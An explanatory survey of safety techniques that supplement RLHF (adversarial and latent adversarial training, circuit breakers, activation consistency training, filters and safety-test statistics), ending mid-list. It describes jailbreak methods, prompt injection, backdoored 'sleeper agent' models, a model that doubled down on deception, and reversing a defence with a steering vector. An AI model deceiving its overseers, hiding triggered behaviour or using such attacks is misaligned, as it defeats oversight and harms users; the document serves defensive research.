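# Safety techniques that supplement RLHF: adversarial training, risk auditing, interpretability and model editing

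## What preference training leaves undone and what was proposed to supplement it

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts. Its activations are the lists of numbers it computes while processing a particular input. Developers first pretrain the network to predict a very large body of text, which gives it broad knowledge but erratic behaviour. They then fine-tune it, training it further on a much smaller set of examples chosen to shape what it does.

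Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known form of fine-tuning, trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer. This does much to turn a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. It does not guarantee how the model behaves on unusual inputs or when someone tries to misuse it, largely because the training optimises for human preference. Researchers have therefore proposed supplementing RLHF with adversarial training, risk assessment and auditing, and interpretability with model editing.

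### How RLHF works

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, describes the standard procedure. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on those answers to get a starting model. RLHF itself then took three steps.

The contractors ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst for each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking was then broken down into pairs in which one response ranked above another. Any two contractors agreed about 73% of the time, so the training data were noisy.

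OpenAI then fitted a reward model, a second network that gives a response y to a prompt x a single score r(x, y). The scores have to reproduce the comparisons under a simple assumption about how people choose:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If two responses have equal scores, a person is equally likely to pick either one. If one scores 2 points higher, the chance of picking it is 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

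In the last step the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of those that score well. The quantity to maximise, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues give it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), is:

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the price of moving. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the reasons for charging it. The penalty discourages reward hacking, in which a model finds outputs that score well without being any good, and it preserves some variety in the responses. The problem also has an exact solution:

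p₁(y | x) = p₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here p₀ is the probability that the starting model gives response y to prompt x, p₁ is the same probability after ideal training, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. So ideal RLHF reweights the responses that the starting model could already give.

### Why rare inputs and hidden capabilities escape

The training objective averages reward over the prompts that developers sample. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage used about 31,000 prompts. If one request in a million is of some dangerous kind, a sample of that size has roughly a 3% chance of containing even one. Even if it does, a response that scores 10 points too low lowers the average reward by about 0.0003.

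The solution above applies to each prompt separately, so a perfectly optimised model would behave well even on a rare prompt, provided that the reward model scored the responses to it correctly. Real training takes a limited number of steps on sampled prompts and relies on generalisation for the rest. This often works. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) reports that fine-tuning mainly in English tends to carry over to many other languages. But generalisation can also fail without warning, as it did for languages with little training text and for requests written in base64, a simple way of encoding text.

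A variant called Safe RLHF trains a separate cost model to score harm and keeps the average cost below a limit. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, object that a low average doesn't rule out severe harm in the worst cases. A model that does 1 point of harm in every answer has the same average cost as one that does 1,000 points of harm in one answer out of 1,000. Their method compares the whole distribution of costs with that of the starting model. They report that its responses are less harmful than Safe RLHF's and competitive in helpfulness, including on a benchmark from outside the training data. The method addresses severe outcomes that the average hides, but not prompts that nobody sampled, because those are missing from the whole distribution.

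Capabilities persist because an exponential is never zero, so any response that the starting model could give keeps some probability, however badly it scores. If the starting model answers a dangerous request 1% of the time, the reward model scores that answer 5 points below a refusal, and β = 1, the ideal result of training is a model that still answers about once in 14,700 attempts. Someone who runs a script overnight may well get the answer, even though the model will almost certainly refuse any single request. A smaller β lowers the probability of an answer, but never to zero. Where the reward model gives every response to a prompt the same score, the exponential cancels out and the ideal result is the same as the starting model.

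The objective also depends only on output probabilities. Suppose that one network has lost the knowledge of how to make a pathogen, while another has learned not to mention it. The capability has been removed from the first network and only suppressed in the second, but if both answer every sampled prompt the same way, they earn the same reward. RLHF has no term that favours removal, and Anwar and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned models largely keep their undesirable capabilities, which special prompts or a little further fine-tuning can bring back. They add that developers can only train against a capability they know about.

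*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, safety fine-tuning mainly changes the first tokens of a response and leaves the probabilities of later tokens close to those of the pretrained model. If so, an attacker who gets a model past the opening words of a refusal is dealing with something much like the model before safety training. The theorem covers supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, the method of Rafailov and colleagues that learns from preference comparisons without a separate reward model. It does not cover the reinforcement learning step of RLHF, so it supports the view that safety training makes shallow changes but does not establish how shallow they are in RLHF.

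### The proposed supplements

The list of supplements comes from *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a survey that sorts the problems of RLHF into those that better practice could fix and those that require something other than RLHF. Casper, Davies and colleagues wrote that RLHF seemed to improve average performance, but that it was "not clear what effects it has on worst-case behavior", and that users had already broken RLHF-trained models with hostile prompts. Section 4.3 covers three groups of techniques, with one short paragraph on each.

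Because deployment differs from training, Casper and colleagues recommend adversarial training, in which developers use tools to generate inputs that make the model misbehave, then train it to behave well on them. They also recommend anomaly detection, to flag strange inputs when they arrive, and security for the training run, since a malicious evaluator could teach the model to misbehave whenever a chosen phrase appears.

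On risk assessment and auditing, they describe evaluations as a further layer of defence after training, but concede that "Passing an evaluation is not proof of safety". They want both developers and second parties to run evaluations, and they expect progress to depend on better red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model fail in order to find its faults.

Casper and colleagues write most hopefully about interpretability, the study of a model's internal computation to explain its behaviour, though they call explaining AI behaviour an unsolved problem. Progress could let researchers check how a model reaches its decisions, and so gain confidence in it without necessarily testing it at length. It could also help red teams find harmful inputs and make model editing possible, meaning targeted changes to weights or activations that alter one fact, capability or behaviour and nothing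 else. Casper and colleagues cite early work that edited factual knowledge and made models more truthful.

These proposals are a research agenda, and most of the argument for them is still missing. They do not show that training on the harmful inputs a team has found protects against those it has not found. They do not establish how much confidence a passed evaluation should add, or whether an edit changes only its target and survives further training. They also do not cover how the techniques affect one another, although a reliable way of editing models might change what the others have to achieve.

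### Who or what causes the failure

Whether any of these techniques helps depends on where the failure comes from. A hostile user normally has black-box access, so they can only send inputs and read outputs. That is enough for many attacks, including jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what it was trained to refuse. Rare harmful inputs still matter because the user is looking for them. Suppression would be an adequate defence if it held for every input such a user could find.

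Someone who downloads an openly released model or steals a secret one has white-box access, which means access to the weights and activations as well as the outputs. They can search for attacks more efficiently and can also change the model. Anwar and colleagues report that a small amount of fine-tuning can undo safety training, so merely suppressing a capability gives little protection. A defence has to remove the capability or at least make it hard to restore.

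The remaining source of failure is the model's own learned aims, which can cause harm without an attacker. Faulty feedback can teach the wrong aim. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged from flat images whether a robotic hand was grasping an object, and the hand learned to place itself between the object and the viewer. Even when feedback is correct, a model can learn to competently pursue something that always accompanied the intended goal during training. The mistake shows only in deployment, on inputs where the two no longer go together, and those inputs may be quite ordinary.

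### When a second technique adds protection

Casper and colleagues recommend defence in depth, which means combining several imperfect safety measures so that one catches failures another misses. The benefit depends on how much their gaps overlap. Suppose three techniques each miss 10% of failures. If the misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of failures get past all three. If all three miss the same failures, 10% get through, the same as with one technique.

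Even a small overlap in what safety techniques miss can greatly increase the share of failures that get past all of them. If three techniques each miss 10% of failures independently, 0.1% get past all three. If a shared weakness defeats all three in 2% of cases and their other misses are independent, each still misses 10% on its own, but about 2% get past all three, twenty times as many. A new technique is therefore best measured by the share it catches of the failures that existing ones miss. For example, if the first technique misses 10% of failures, adding one that independently misses half of all failures reduces the total missed to 5%, while adding one that misses the same 10% as the first leaves the total unchanged.

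These percentages also hold only if failures occur at random. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, a hostile user who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Casper and colleagues warned that measures with separate weaknesses might be hard to find, because many of RLHF's problems are not unique to RLHF. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026), a paper for the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, examined whether alignment techniques share weaknesses. Dung and Mai chose seven techniques and seven failure modes, meaning conditions under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. They worked out by argument, without running experiments, which conditions threaten each technique.

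RLHF escapes two of the seven conditions on their analysis. It is cheap enough that developers will use it, and it gives separate AI systems no opening to collude. Five conditions defeat it:

- very high or suddenly rising capabilities
- an early tendency to deceive, in which a model feigns good behaviour during training
- emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on a narrow bad task such as writing insecure code makes a model misbehave broadly
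- tasks whose results are about as hard to judge as to produce
- dangerous generalisation from the alignment training itself

The other six techniques share these weaknesses to very different degrees, according to the table in which Dung and Mai summarise their judgements.

| Technique | How it works | Which of RLHF's five weaknesses it shares |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | An AI model gives the feedback, guided by written principles | All five |
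| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | All five |
| AI debate | Two models argue opposite sides before a human judge | All except deception |
| Representation engineering | Researchers locate internal representations of concepts such as honesty and alter them | Deception, dangerous generalisation |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker models and trains them on the combined result | Dangerous generalisation |
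| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | None for certain; rising capabilities unclear |

The techniques that fit most easily into current practice share almost all their weaknesses, and Dung and Mai conclude that relying on them alone carries high risk. The two techniques that share the fewest weaknesses with RLHF would reduce performance far more or require far more human labour.

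The table is only a rough guide. The paper describes its analysis as exploratory, and its text contradicts the table in places, saying that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and that rising capabilities do threaten Scientist AI. The ticks and crosses aren't probabilities, so they can't be used in the calculation above. The paper also sets aside safety evaluations and doesn't list adversarial training, so representation engineering is the only technique it scores from the three groups that Casper and colleagues proposed. By that scoring, adding representation engineering to RLHF would cover three of the five weaknesses. It would not cover deception or dangerous generalisation, both of which involve a model that has learned the wrong aims.

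## Adversarial training on inputs and on internal activations

Developers can apply adversarial training to a model's inputs or to its activations. In both cases, its value depends on whether it also protects against failures that the developers did not find.

### The objective and one round of training

Fine-tuning needs a loss, a number that is small when the model's response is close to the one developers want and large when it isn't. Ordinary fine-tuning makes the average loss over the training prompts as small as possible:

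minimise over θ: average of L(M(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here θ stands for the weights, M(xᵢ) for the model's response to prompt xᵢ, and yᵢ for the wanted response. Adversarial training puts a search inside this formula:

minimise over θ: average of [ maximum over a in A of L(M(a(xᵢ)), yᵢ) ]

A is the set of changes that an attacker may make to a prompt, and a is one of them. The inner maximization searches for the change that produces the highest loss, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to lower that loss, so this is called a min-max objective. If the loss is uniformly low, the model behaves well on the worst version of each training prompt.

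Developers cannot compute that maximum exactly for a language model because there are too many possible prompts, so they approximate it in rounds. For example, a model might refuse a plain request for help with a crime. A search tries altered versions of the request until the model answers one. A person or a rule decides what the model should have said, usually a refusal. Training then raises the probability of the refusal and lowers that of the harmful answer.

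The weights have changed, so the search has to start again. The old prompt probably no longer works, and the new worst case may look different. Developers who use a fixed list of hostile prompts skip this step, and their model can do well simply by learning the list.

### A test on injury-free stories

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tried the method on a task where an injury to a fictional character stood in for a catastrophe. Their system had to continue a three-sentence story excerpt with a sentence in which nobody was injured. A language model wrote candidate sentences, and a separate classifier estimated the probability that each described an injury. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system threw the candidate away and drew another.

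The researchers applied adversarial training to the classifier only. They first trained it on about 166,000 labelled examples drawn from fan fiction, then attacked it in three ways and retrained it after each:

- Contractors wrote injurious passages by hand that the classifier scored as safe (1,492 training examples).
- GPT-3 paraphrased passages that had already worked (12,514 examples).
- Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it (4,904 examples).

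Most earlier research on image classifiers had allowed only tiny changes to a picture, which don't affect its correct label. Ziegler and colleagues did not limit their attackers in this way. Changing one word can turn an injury into a near miss, so people had to label every new example.

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The failures they found also became less blatant. The original classifier let through a line implying that a character had just lost his only hand, while the worst failure in a small sample from the final classifier hinted that someone's father had died. Passages that got past the final classifier got past the earlier ones nearly as often, so the extra training does not seem to have introduced many new weaknesses.

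Adversarial training slowed the contractors' attacks, but 26 minutes is still not much of an obstacle to someone who wants a catastrophe. The failure rate on ordinary text didn't measurably improve. In a fresh sample of about 100,000 passages, of which 2,447 contained injuries, the classifier missed two injuries before adversarial training and two afterwards, though the test could not have detected a modest improvement with numbers this small. The researchers could also still write passages with explicit injuries that the classifier missed, partly because they used different tactics from the contractors.

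### Automating the search

Contractors can explore only a small part of what a general-purpose model might do. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) therefore provides a benchmark for automated red teaming, with 510 harmful behaviours that attacks try to elicit. The paper compares 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. No attack or defence worked well in every case, and larger models were no more robust than smaller ones. The benchmark reserves 410 behaviours for testing and forbids developers to tune on them, so that they can't get a good score by memorising the test.

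The same paper introduced Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), an adversarial training method. Automated attacks had taken so much compute that one earlier experiment trained on a fixed set of adversarial prompts, and another generated new ones only four times during training. R2D2 keeps a pool of adversarial strings and continually improves them against the model's current weights. Its search method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the model's gradients to choose which tokens to replace. A gradient shows how a small change in each number would change the loss. R2D2 then trains the model away from the harmful answer and towards a refusal.

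Mazeika and colleagues reported the best robustness to GCG of any defence at the time. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, later applied R2D2 to Llama2-7B-chat, a 7-billion-parameter chat model from Meta. The success rate of GCG fell from 16.8% to 0.7%, a factor of 24. The success rate of PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request in ordinary prose, fell from 17.7% to 6.5%, a factor of less than 3. Training against GCG therefore also helped against a very different attack, but much less.

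R2D2 also reduced the share of harmless requests that the model answered from 97.6% to 93.8%, and the model's score on a test of conversational quality from 0.633 to 0.569. It took about 6,500 times as many passes through the network as plain refusal training, which uses a fixed set of harmful requests and no attack.

### Failures that the search does not find

The min-max objective covers every change in A, but a real search reaches only a subset S. The worst loss over S can never exceed the worst loss over A, so a search that finds nothing harmful does not set an upper limit on how badly the model can behave. Adversarial training fixes the failures in S, but fixing failures outside S depends on generalisation.

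The experiments above suggest that training generalises to some attacks it did not include, but how far depends on what the model has learned. It might learn to recognise harmful requests in any form, or it might learn the features typical of prompts that a particular search produces, and both would look equally good in training. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, a position paper, compares current practice to a cat-and-mouse game in which developers patch one attack while many similar ones still work. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreaks and defences, point out that a defender has to anticipate every attack because an attacker needs only one that works.

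Backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger, are especially hard to train away because a search for bad inputs may never hit the trigger. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models, including one that made the model behave harmfully when a prompt indicated that the year was 2024. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the bad behaviour could persist through later supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and adversarial training. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more accurately, which hid the behaviour better and made the model look safe.

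Suppose a backdoored model misbehaves on its trigger and also, by accident, on a few similar prompts. A red team finds the similar prompts and trains the model to behave well on them. This training could remove the bad behaviour altogether or restrict it to the exact trigger. Both outcomes get the same score, and restricting the behaviour may take a smaller change to the weights. If that happens, the red team finds no failures in its next search, even though the backdoor is still there.

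*Sleeper Agents* studied model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known fault. It shows that standard training can leave a hidden conditional behaviour in place, and that good behaviour after adversarial training is weak evidence that no such behaviour exists. It does not show whether or how often ordinary training produces backdoors.

It is also unclear whether a fault that arose naturally would be as hard to remove. Hubinger and colleagues trained the bad behaviour in directly and tied it to a clear trigger. A natural fault might have a less well-defined trigger, so a search would find it sooner. Or it might depend on abilities that the model uses for everything else, which would make it harder to train away. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* also cites a natural example of persistence, from tests by Apollo Research, which evaluates models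 for deception. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 sometimes doubled down on its deception when testers asked follow-up questions. But the deception persisted only within a conversation, which is little evidence of whether further training would have removed it.

### Moving the attack inside the network

Latent adversarial training (LAT) attacks the model's activations instead of its prompts. A language model processes text in a sequence of layers, so one can split it at some layer into two functions. The function f turns the prompt into activations, and g turns those activations into a response. Ordinary adversarial training changes the prompt before f receives it:

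minimise over θ: sum of L(g(f(a(xᵢ))), yᵢ)

LAT leaves the prompt alone and adds a disturbance δᵢ between the two halves:

minimise over θ: sum of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

The length of the disturbance, ‖δᵢ‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and ε is the limit that the researchers choose for this length. Without a limit, the disturbance could overwrite what the prompt contributed.

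In untargeted LAT, the attack chooses the disturbance that takes the model furthest from the wanted response yᵢ:

δᵢ = the δ that maximises L(g(f(xᵢ) + δ), yᵢ)

In targeted LAT, the attack aims at a particular bad response, written ỹᵢ, such as a full answer to a dangerous request:

δᵢ = the δ that minimises L(g(f(xᵢ) + δ), ỹᵢ)

Sheshadri and colleagues found δᵢ using projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps in the direction that most helps the attack and shortens the disturbance whenever it exceeds the limit. They disturbed four layers spread through the network, only at the prompt positions. To preserve the model's general ability, they also trained it on harmless conversations or penalised changes in its behaviour on them.

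Activations are continuous, so an attack can follow the gradient directly, which takes much less computation than trying out replacement tokens. Attacking activations may also expose failures that no prompt search has found. A secret trigger affects a model's response by changing its activations, so a perturbation might reproduce that effect even if nobody knows the trigger. But some perturbations may not correspond to any possible text, and training against those could reduce the model's abilities without any benefit.

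### What latent adversarial training achieved

Sheshadri and colleagues tested targeted latent adversarial training (LAT) on jailbreaks, backdoors and unlearning, which is training meant to remove specific knowledge from a model.

To train models against jailbreaks, they assembled harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. They gave one version of each model refusal training on this data, and another version refusal training plus LAT and a related method that disturbs the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the input tokens. The table gives their results for Meta's Llama3-8B-instruct.

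| Measure | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with embedding-space training and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of direct requests | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Success when the attacker supplies the start of the answer (prefilling) | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Success of PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Success of GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
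| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

The prefilling result is relevant to the concern that safety training changes little beyond the first words of a response. When the attack supplied those words, the original model gave a harmful answer almost half the time. Refusal training prevented most of these harmful answers, and the combined method halved the remainder but lowered the MMLU score by 2.5 points. Refusal training alone made the model more vulnerable to PAIR, although it helped against the other attacks.

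The Llama3-8B experiment added LAT and embedding-space training at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from LAT. On Llama2-7B, embedding-space training without LAT reduced the success rate of prefilling attacks from 27.7% to 4.3%. The absolute rates are also uncertain, because an automatic grader judged the answers, and the researchers estimate that in some cases most of the successes it reported were mistakes. Still, the combined method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure for Llama2-7B, with over 700 times fewer passes through the network and about 36 times less GPU time.

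Untargeted LAT did about as well as targeted LAT against some attacks and much worse against others, so it helps to know what kind of bad response to target. In manual tests, even the model with the combined training still gave harmful instructions when the request was part of an innocent-looking history question.

For backdoors, they took five models that other researchers had trained to answer harmfully whenever a secret phrase appeared. They assumed that the defender didn't know the phrase but had a rough idea of the harmful behaviour. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), with and without LAT, to train each model to prefer harmless responses, and scored the results with a reward model that rates safer answers higher.

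DPO alone did little in most cases and made one backdoor stronger. Adding LAT greatly improved the results for all five models. One model scored −6.95 on prompts with its trigger before repair, −1.27 after DPO, and 2.78 after DPO with LAT. Its trigger still had some effect after the repair, since the model scored 3.92 without it. Another repaired model scored 3.95 without its trigger but only about 0 with it. Adding LAT lowered MMLU scores by less than one point compared with DPO alone.

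Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment doesn't fully support their suggestion that LAT solves the problem that *Sleeper Agents* posed. The defender already knew that the hidden behaviour was giving harmful answers and had harmful text to use as a target. If nobody has guessed what a model is hiding, targeted LAT has no target to train against. The five models also weren't the ones that Hubinger and colleagues had trained.

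The unlearning experiments come closest to testing whether LAT removes a capability or only suppresses it. In one, the researchers trained Llama2-7B to lose its knowledge of the Harry Potter books, then tried to recover that knowledge with plot summaries, Spanish translations and jailbreaks. LAT made the unlearning more thorough. When the prompt included a summary, a measure of the model's familiarity with the books was 0.575 before unlearning, 0.116 after unlearning without LAT and 0.039 after unlearning with it. The model's MMLU score fell from 46.7% to 45.6% without LAT and to 43.9% with it.

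Another experiment tested whether latent adversarial training (LAT) helps remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. Zephyr initially scored 62.5% on multiple-choice biology questions, where guessing gives 25%. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the dangerous text badly, lowered the score to 37.4%. Adding LAT lowered it further to 26.9%.

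In a relearning test, researchers then trained the unlearned models a little further, on the same two examples up to 20 times, to see how easily the knowledge returned. This brought the gradient-ascent model back to 63.0% and the version with LAT to 55.4%. Across these experiments, which also used RMU, a method that scrambles activations on dangerous text, relearning restored an average of 74.7% of the lost performance without LAT and 59.9% with it. Two examples can't have taught the models much biology, so most of the knowledge must still have been there. LAT made the suppression harder to undo, but the near-chance score before relearning overstated how much knowledge was gone.

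All of these models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. LAT was awkward to tune, and its results depended on the choice of data, layers and disturbance size. The jailbreak tests covered six kinds of attack, none of which adapted to the defence by training against it. Sheshadri and colleagues write that their results support, but do not yet confirm, the idea that LAT removes the internal mechanisms behind bad behaviour.

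### Training activations towards a chosen state

Instead of searching for the worst disturbance, developers can specify what a model's activations should look like on dangerous inputs and train the model towards that. Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, use this approach. Developers collect harmful material and fine-tune the model so that its activations on that material are at right angles to the original ones. This disrupts the computation that would have led to a harmful answer. The method needs no catalogue of jailbreaks, since it reacts to harmful content however the user obtained it. But it relies on the collected material to represent the harms that matter, so developers still have a coverage problem, with harms instead of jailbreaks.

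Activation consistency training (ACT) uses a different target state, the model's own reaction to a plainly worded request. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, tested it in May 2026 on five reasoning models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Each training example pairs a plain harmful request with a disguised version that gets past the original model. ACT then minimises:

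sum over layers ℓ and positions t of ‖h(disguised)[ℓ, t] − h₀(plain)[ℓ, t]‖²

Here h denotes the activations of the model in training, and h₀ those of the original model, which stay fixed. The sum covers only the last few tokens before the response begins, typically about six. These tokens mark the end of the user's message and the start of the model's turn, so they are identical for both versions of the request. If the original model refuses the plain request, a model in nearly the same internal state should refuse the disguised one too. Another term keeps the activations on harmless prompts close to their original values.

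About 100 pairs per model were enough for training. Shah and colleagues compared ACT with an output-based method that trains the model to answer a disguised request exactly as the original model answers the plain one. To test the defences, they used reinforcement learning to train a new attacker model against each defended model, so the attacker could learn that defence's weak points. Each attacker had 40 attempts at each harmful behaviour, and a single success counted as a break.

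They also tested ACT against prompt injection, in which an attacker puts new instructions for the model inside a document or other data. The attacker had eight attempts per example in this test.

| Model | Jailbreaks: undefended | Jailbreaks: ACT | Jailbreaks: output training | Injections: undefended | Injections: ACT | Points lost on MMLU with ACT (jailbreak version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
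| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 1% | 100% | 37% | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 0% | 30% | 96% | 59% | 5.3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 0% | 15% | 91% | 50% | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 14% | 36% | 100% | 63% | 3.5 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 33% | 57% | 100% | 96% | 2.7 |

These are strong results against jailbreaks, since the attacker had trained on each defence. But ACT reduced general ability more than output training did, and output training lowered MMLU scores by 0.4 to 2.4 points. ACT was also much weaker against prompt injection, and on Gemma it barely worked.

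The injection results also show how much a fixed test can overstate a defence's robustness. On one benchmark, ACT reduced the average success rate of prewritten injections against Qwen3-8B from 64.8% to 0.7%, but the trained attacker succeeded on 59.3% of examples. Part of the gap arises because the trained attacker needed only one success in eight attempts, but a real attacker would also try repeatedly.

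In a further experiment, Shah and colleagues replaced a defended model's reasoning with reasoning in which the undefended model had already decided to comply. The models with ACT still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of those with output training lost much of their protection. In Qwen3-8B, the defence worked largely through a single direction in the activations. When the researchers subtracted a large enough multiple of it, in effect using a steering vector in reverse, the model complied with most jailbreaks again. The same change had only a partial effect in three of the other models. The dangerous capability was therefore still there, and anyone with white-box access could unlock it.

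Shah and colleagues did not test attacks that use the model's gradients or check whether the defence survives further fine-tuning. Their attacker models were also small, with 7 billion parameters for jailbreaks and 1.5 billion for injections, so a stronger attacker might do better.

Franco tested three Anthropic models for *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). Judging by the results, frontier models now resist most hostile prompts, but none is fully robust, and a newer model is not always more robust than an older one.

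### Separate classifiers

Developers can use the same adversarial data to train a separate classifier that screens prompts before they reach the model, or responses before they reach the user. Each failure that a search finds comes with a text and a verdict on whether it is harmful, which is all the classifier needs for training. Ziegler and colleagues built an output classifier of this kind, which discarded any sentence with more than about a 0.2% predicted chance of describing an injury.

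That threshold was strict enough to reject about a quarter of harmless sentences. Human raters still judged the filtered stories about as good as unfiltered ones, because the story generator could try again after a rejection. But if a classifier that screens users' questions rejected a quarter of the harmless ones, those questions would go unanswered.

Xu and colleagues point out that many filters work with any model, whereas fine-tuning must be repeated for each one. But filters add computation to every request. Mazeika and colleagues recommend combining them with defences inside the model, since a model that has already been manipulated into complying could also disguise its answer to get past an output filter. However, if developers train both the model and the classifier on the results of the same search, an attack that the search missed may well get past both.

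## What passing a safety test does and does not show

Adversarial training stops when the search stops finding failures. Developers then have to decide whether the model is safe enough to release, and much of their evidence comes from tests it passed. How far those results justify a release depends on the kind of test and on assumptions that the tests cannot check.

### Kinds of test and the claims they support

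A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something, such as write a program that breaks into a web browser. A propensity evaluation measures how often a model does something when it has a choice, such as leaving a known fault out of a report on its own code. In red teaming, testers look for any input that makes the model fail. A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step.

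| Method | What a bad result establishes | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | The model can do the dangerous task | The model did not manage the task with the prompts, tools and training that the testers tried |
| Propensity evaluation | The model misbehaves at some measured rate in the tested situations | The rate is low in situations like those |
| Red teaming | The model has a fault that someone can trigger | This team found no fault with the time, skill and access it had |
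| Safety case | At least one step in the argument fails | The planned use is acceptably safe if every premise is true |

Failing a safety test is usually stronger evidence than passing one. One working exploit proves that the model can write exploits, but a hundred unsuccessful attempts to get one might only mean that the testers used poor prompts.

A model can also get worse on one kind of test while it improves on another. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, its report on how it tested the model, says that without safety filters Opus 4.8 produced a fully working attack on the Firefox browser for 8.8% of targets, against 1.2% for its predecessor, Opus 4.7. On a propensity test, Opus 4.8 failed to mention faults in 3.7% of summaries of its own code, against 27.6% for Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model. Filters cut Opus 4.8's score on one cyberattack test from 78.8% to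 1.0%, but a red team would have to test whether a determined user could get past them.

The steps of a safety case can depend heavily on one another. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research assess whether its models could subvert their developers' intentions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will examine:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
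- Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

If subversive reasoning cannot be detected, a clean record in tests and internal use is weak evidence that a model is safe, because the model could have attempted subversion without anyone noticing.

### How much a clean run of tests proves

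Suppose that a model fails on each use with probability p, independently of every other use. The probability that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the failure rate at which a clean run would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model has no failures in 3,000 tests, testers can reasonably reject any failure rate above about 0.1%, since a higher rate would produce a clean run less than one time in 20. They cannot rule out a rate of 0.1%, at which a model used 100 million times would fail about 100,000 times.

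The bound is an upper limit rather than an estimate, so the true rate could be zero. Lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many tests. To rule out more than one expected failure in 100 million uses, developers would need about 300 million tests without a failure, three times the number of uses. How many failures are tolerable depends on the harm each one could do. 100,000 rude replies may be tolerable, but even one set of working instructions for a pathogen may be too many.

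This assumes that tests are independent draws from real use, but safety tests rarely are. Testers often write a few scenarios and reword them many times. If 3,000 prompts come from 30 scenarios and the model treats every rewording of a scenario alike, the testers have only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 9.5%.

Tests also leave out some kinds of use. Suppose 1% of real uses are long sessions with unfamiliar software, and the model fails in 5% of those sessions. That would cause 50,000 failures in 100 million uses, and tests with short questions would not reveal them, no matter how many were run.

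Hostile users choose their inputs and try again when they fail. When attackers could make up to 200 attempts against Opus 4.8 while it operated a computer, they succeeded 57% of the time even with safeguards on, compared with 14.3% for Opus 4.7. The average success rate over single attempts would have been much lower.

Safety tests also become less informative when developers train the model on the failures they find. If the model then passes the same tests, the result partly reflects what it has just learned from them. This is why HarmBench reserves most of its behaviours for testing.

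Some of these biases can make a model look less safe than it is. Red-team prompts are much harsher than ordinary requests, so a model's failure rate on them may be far higher than in everyday use. But to convert one rate into the other, testers would have to know how often each kind of input occurs and how often the model fails on it.

### The argument from a passed test to a safe deployment

Someone who relies on a passed test to release a model is making an argument like this:

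1. The model passed the tests.
2. The test inputs represent the inputs it will meet in use.
3. The testers drew out the model's full ability.
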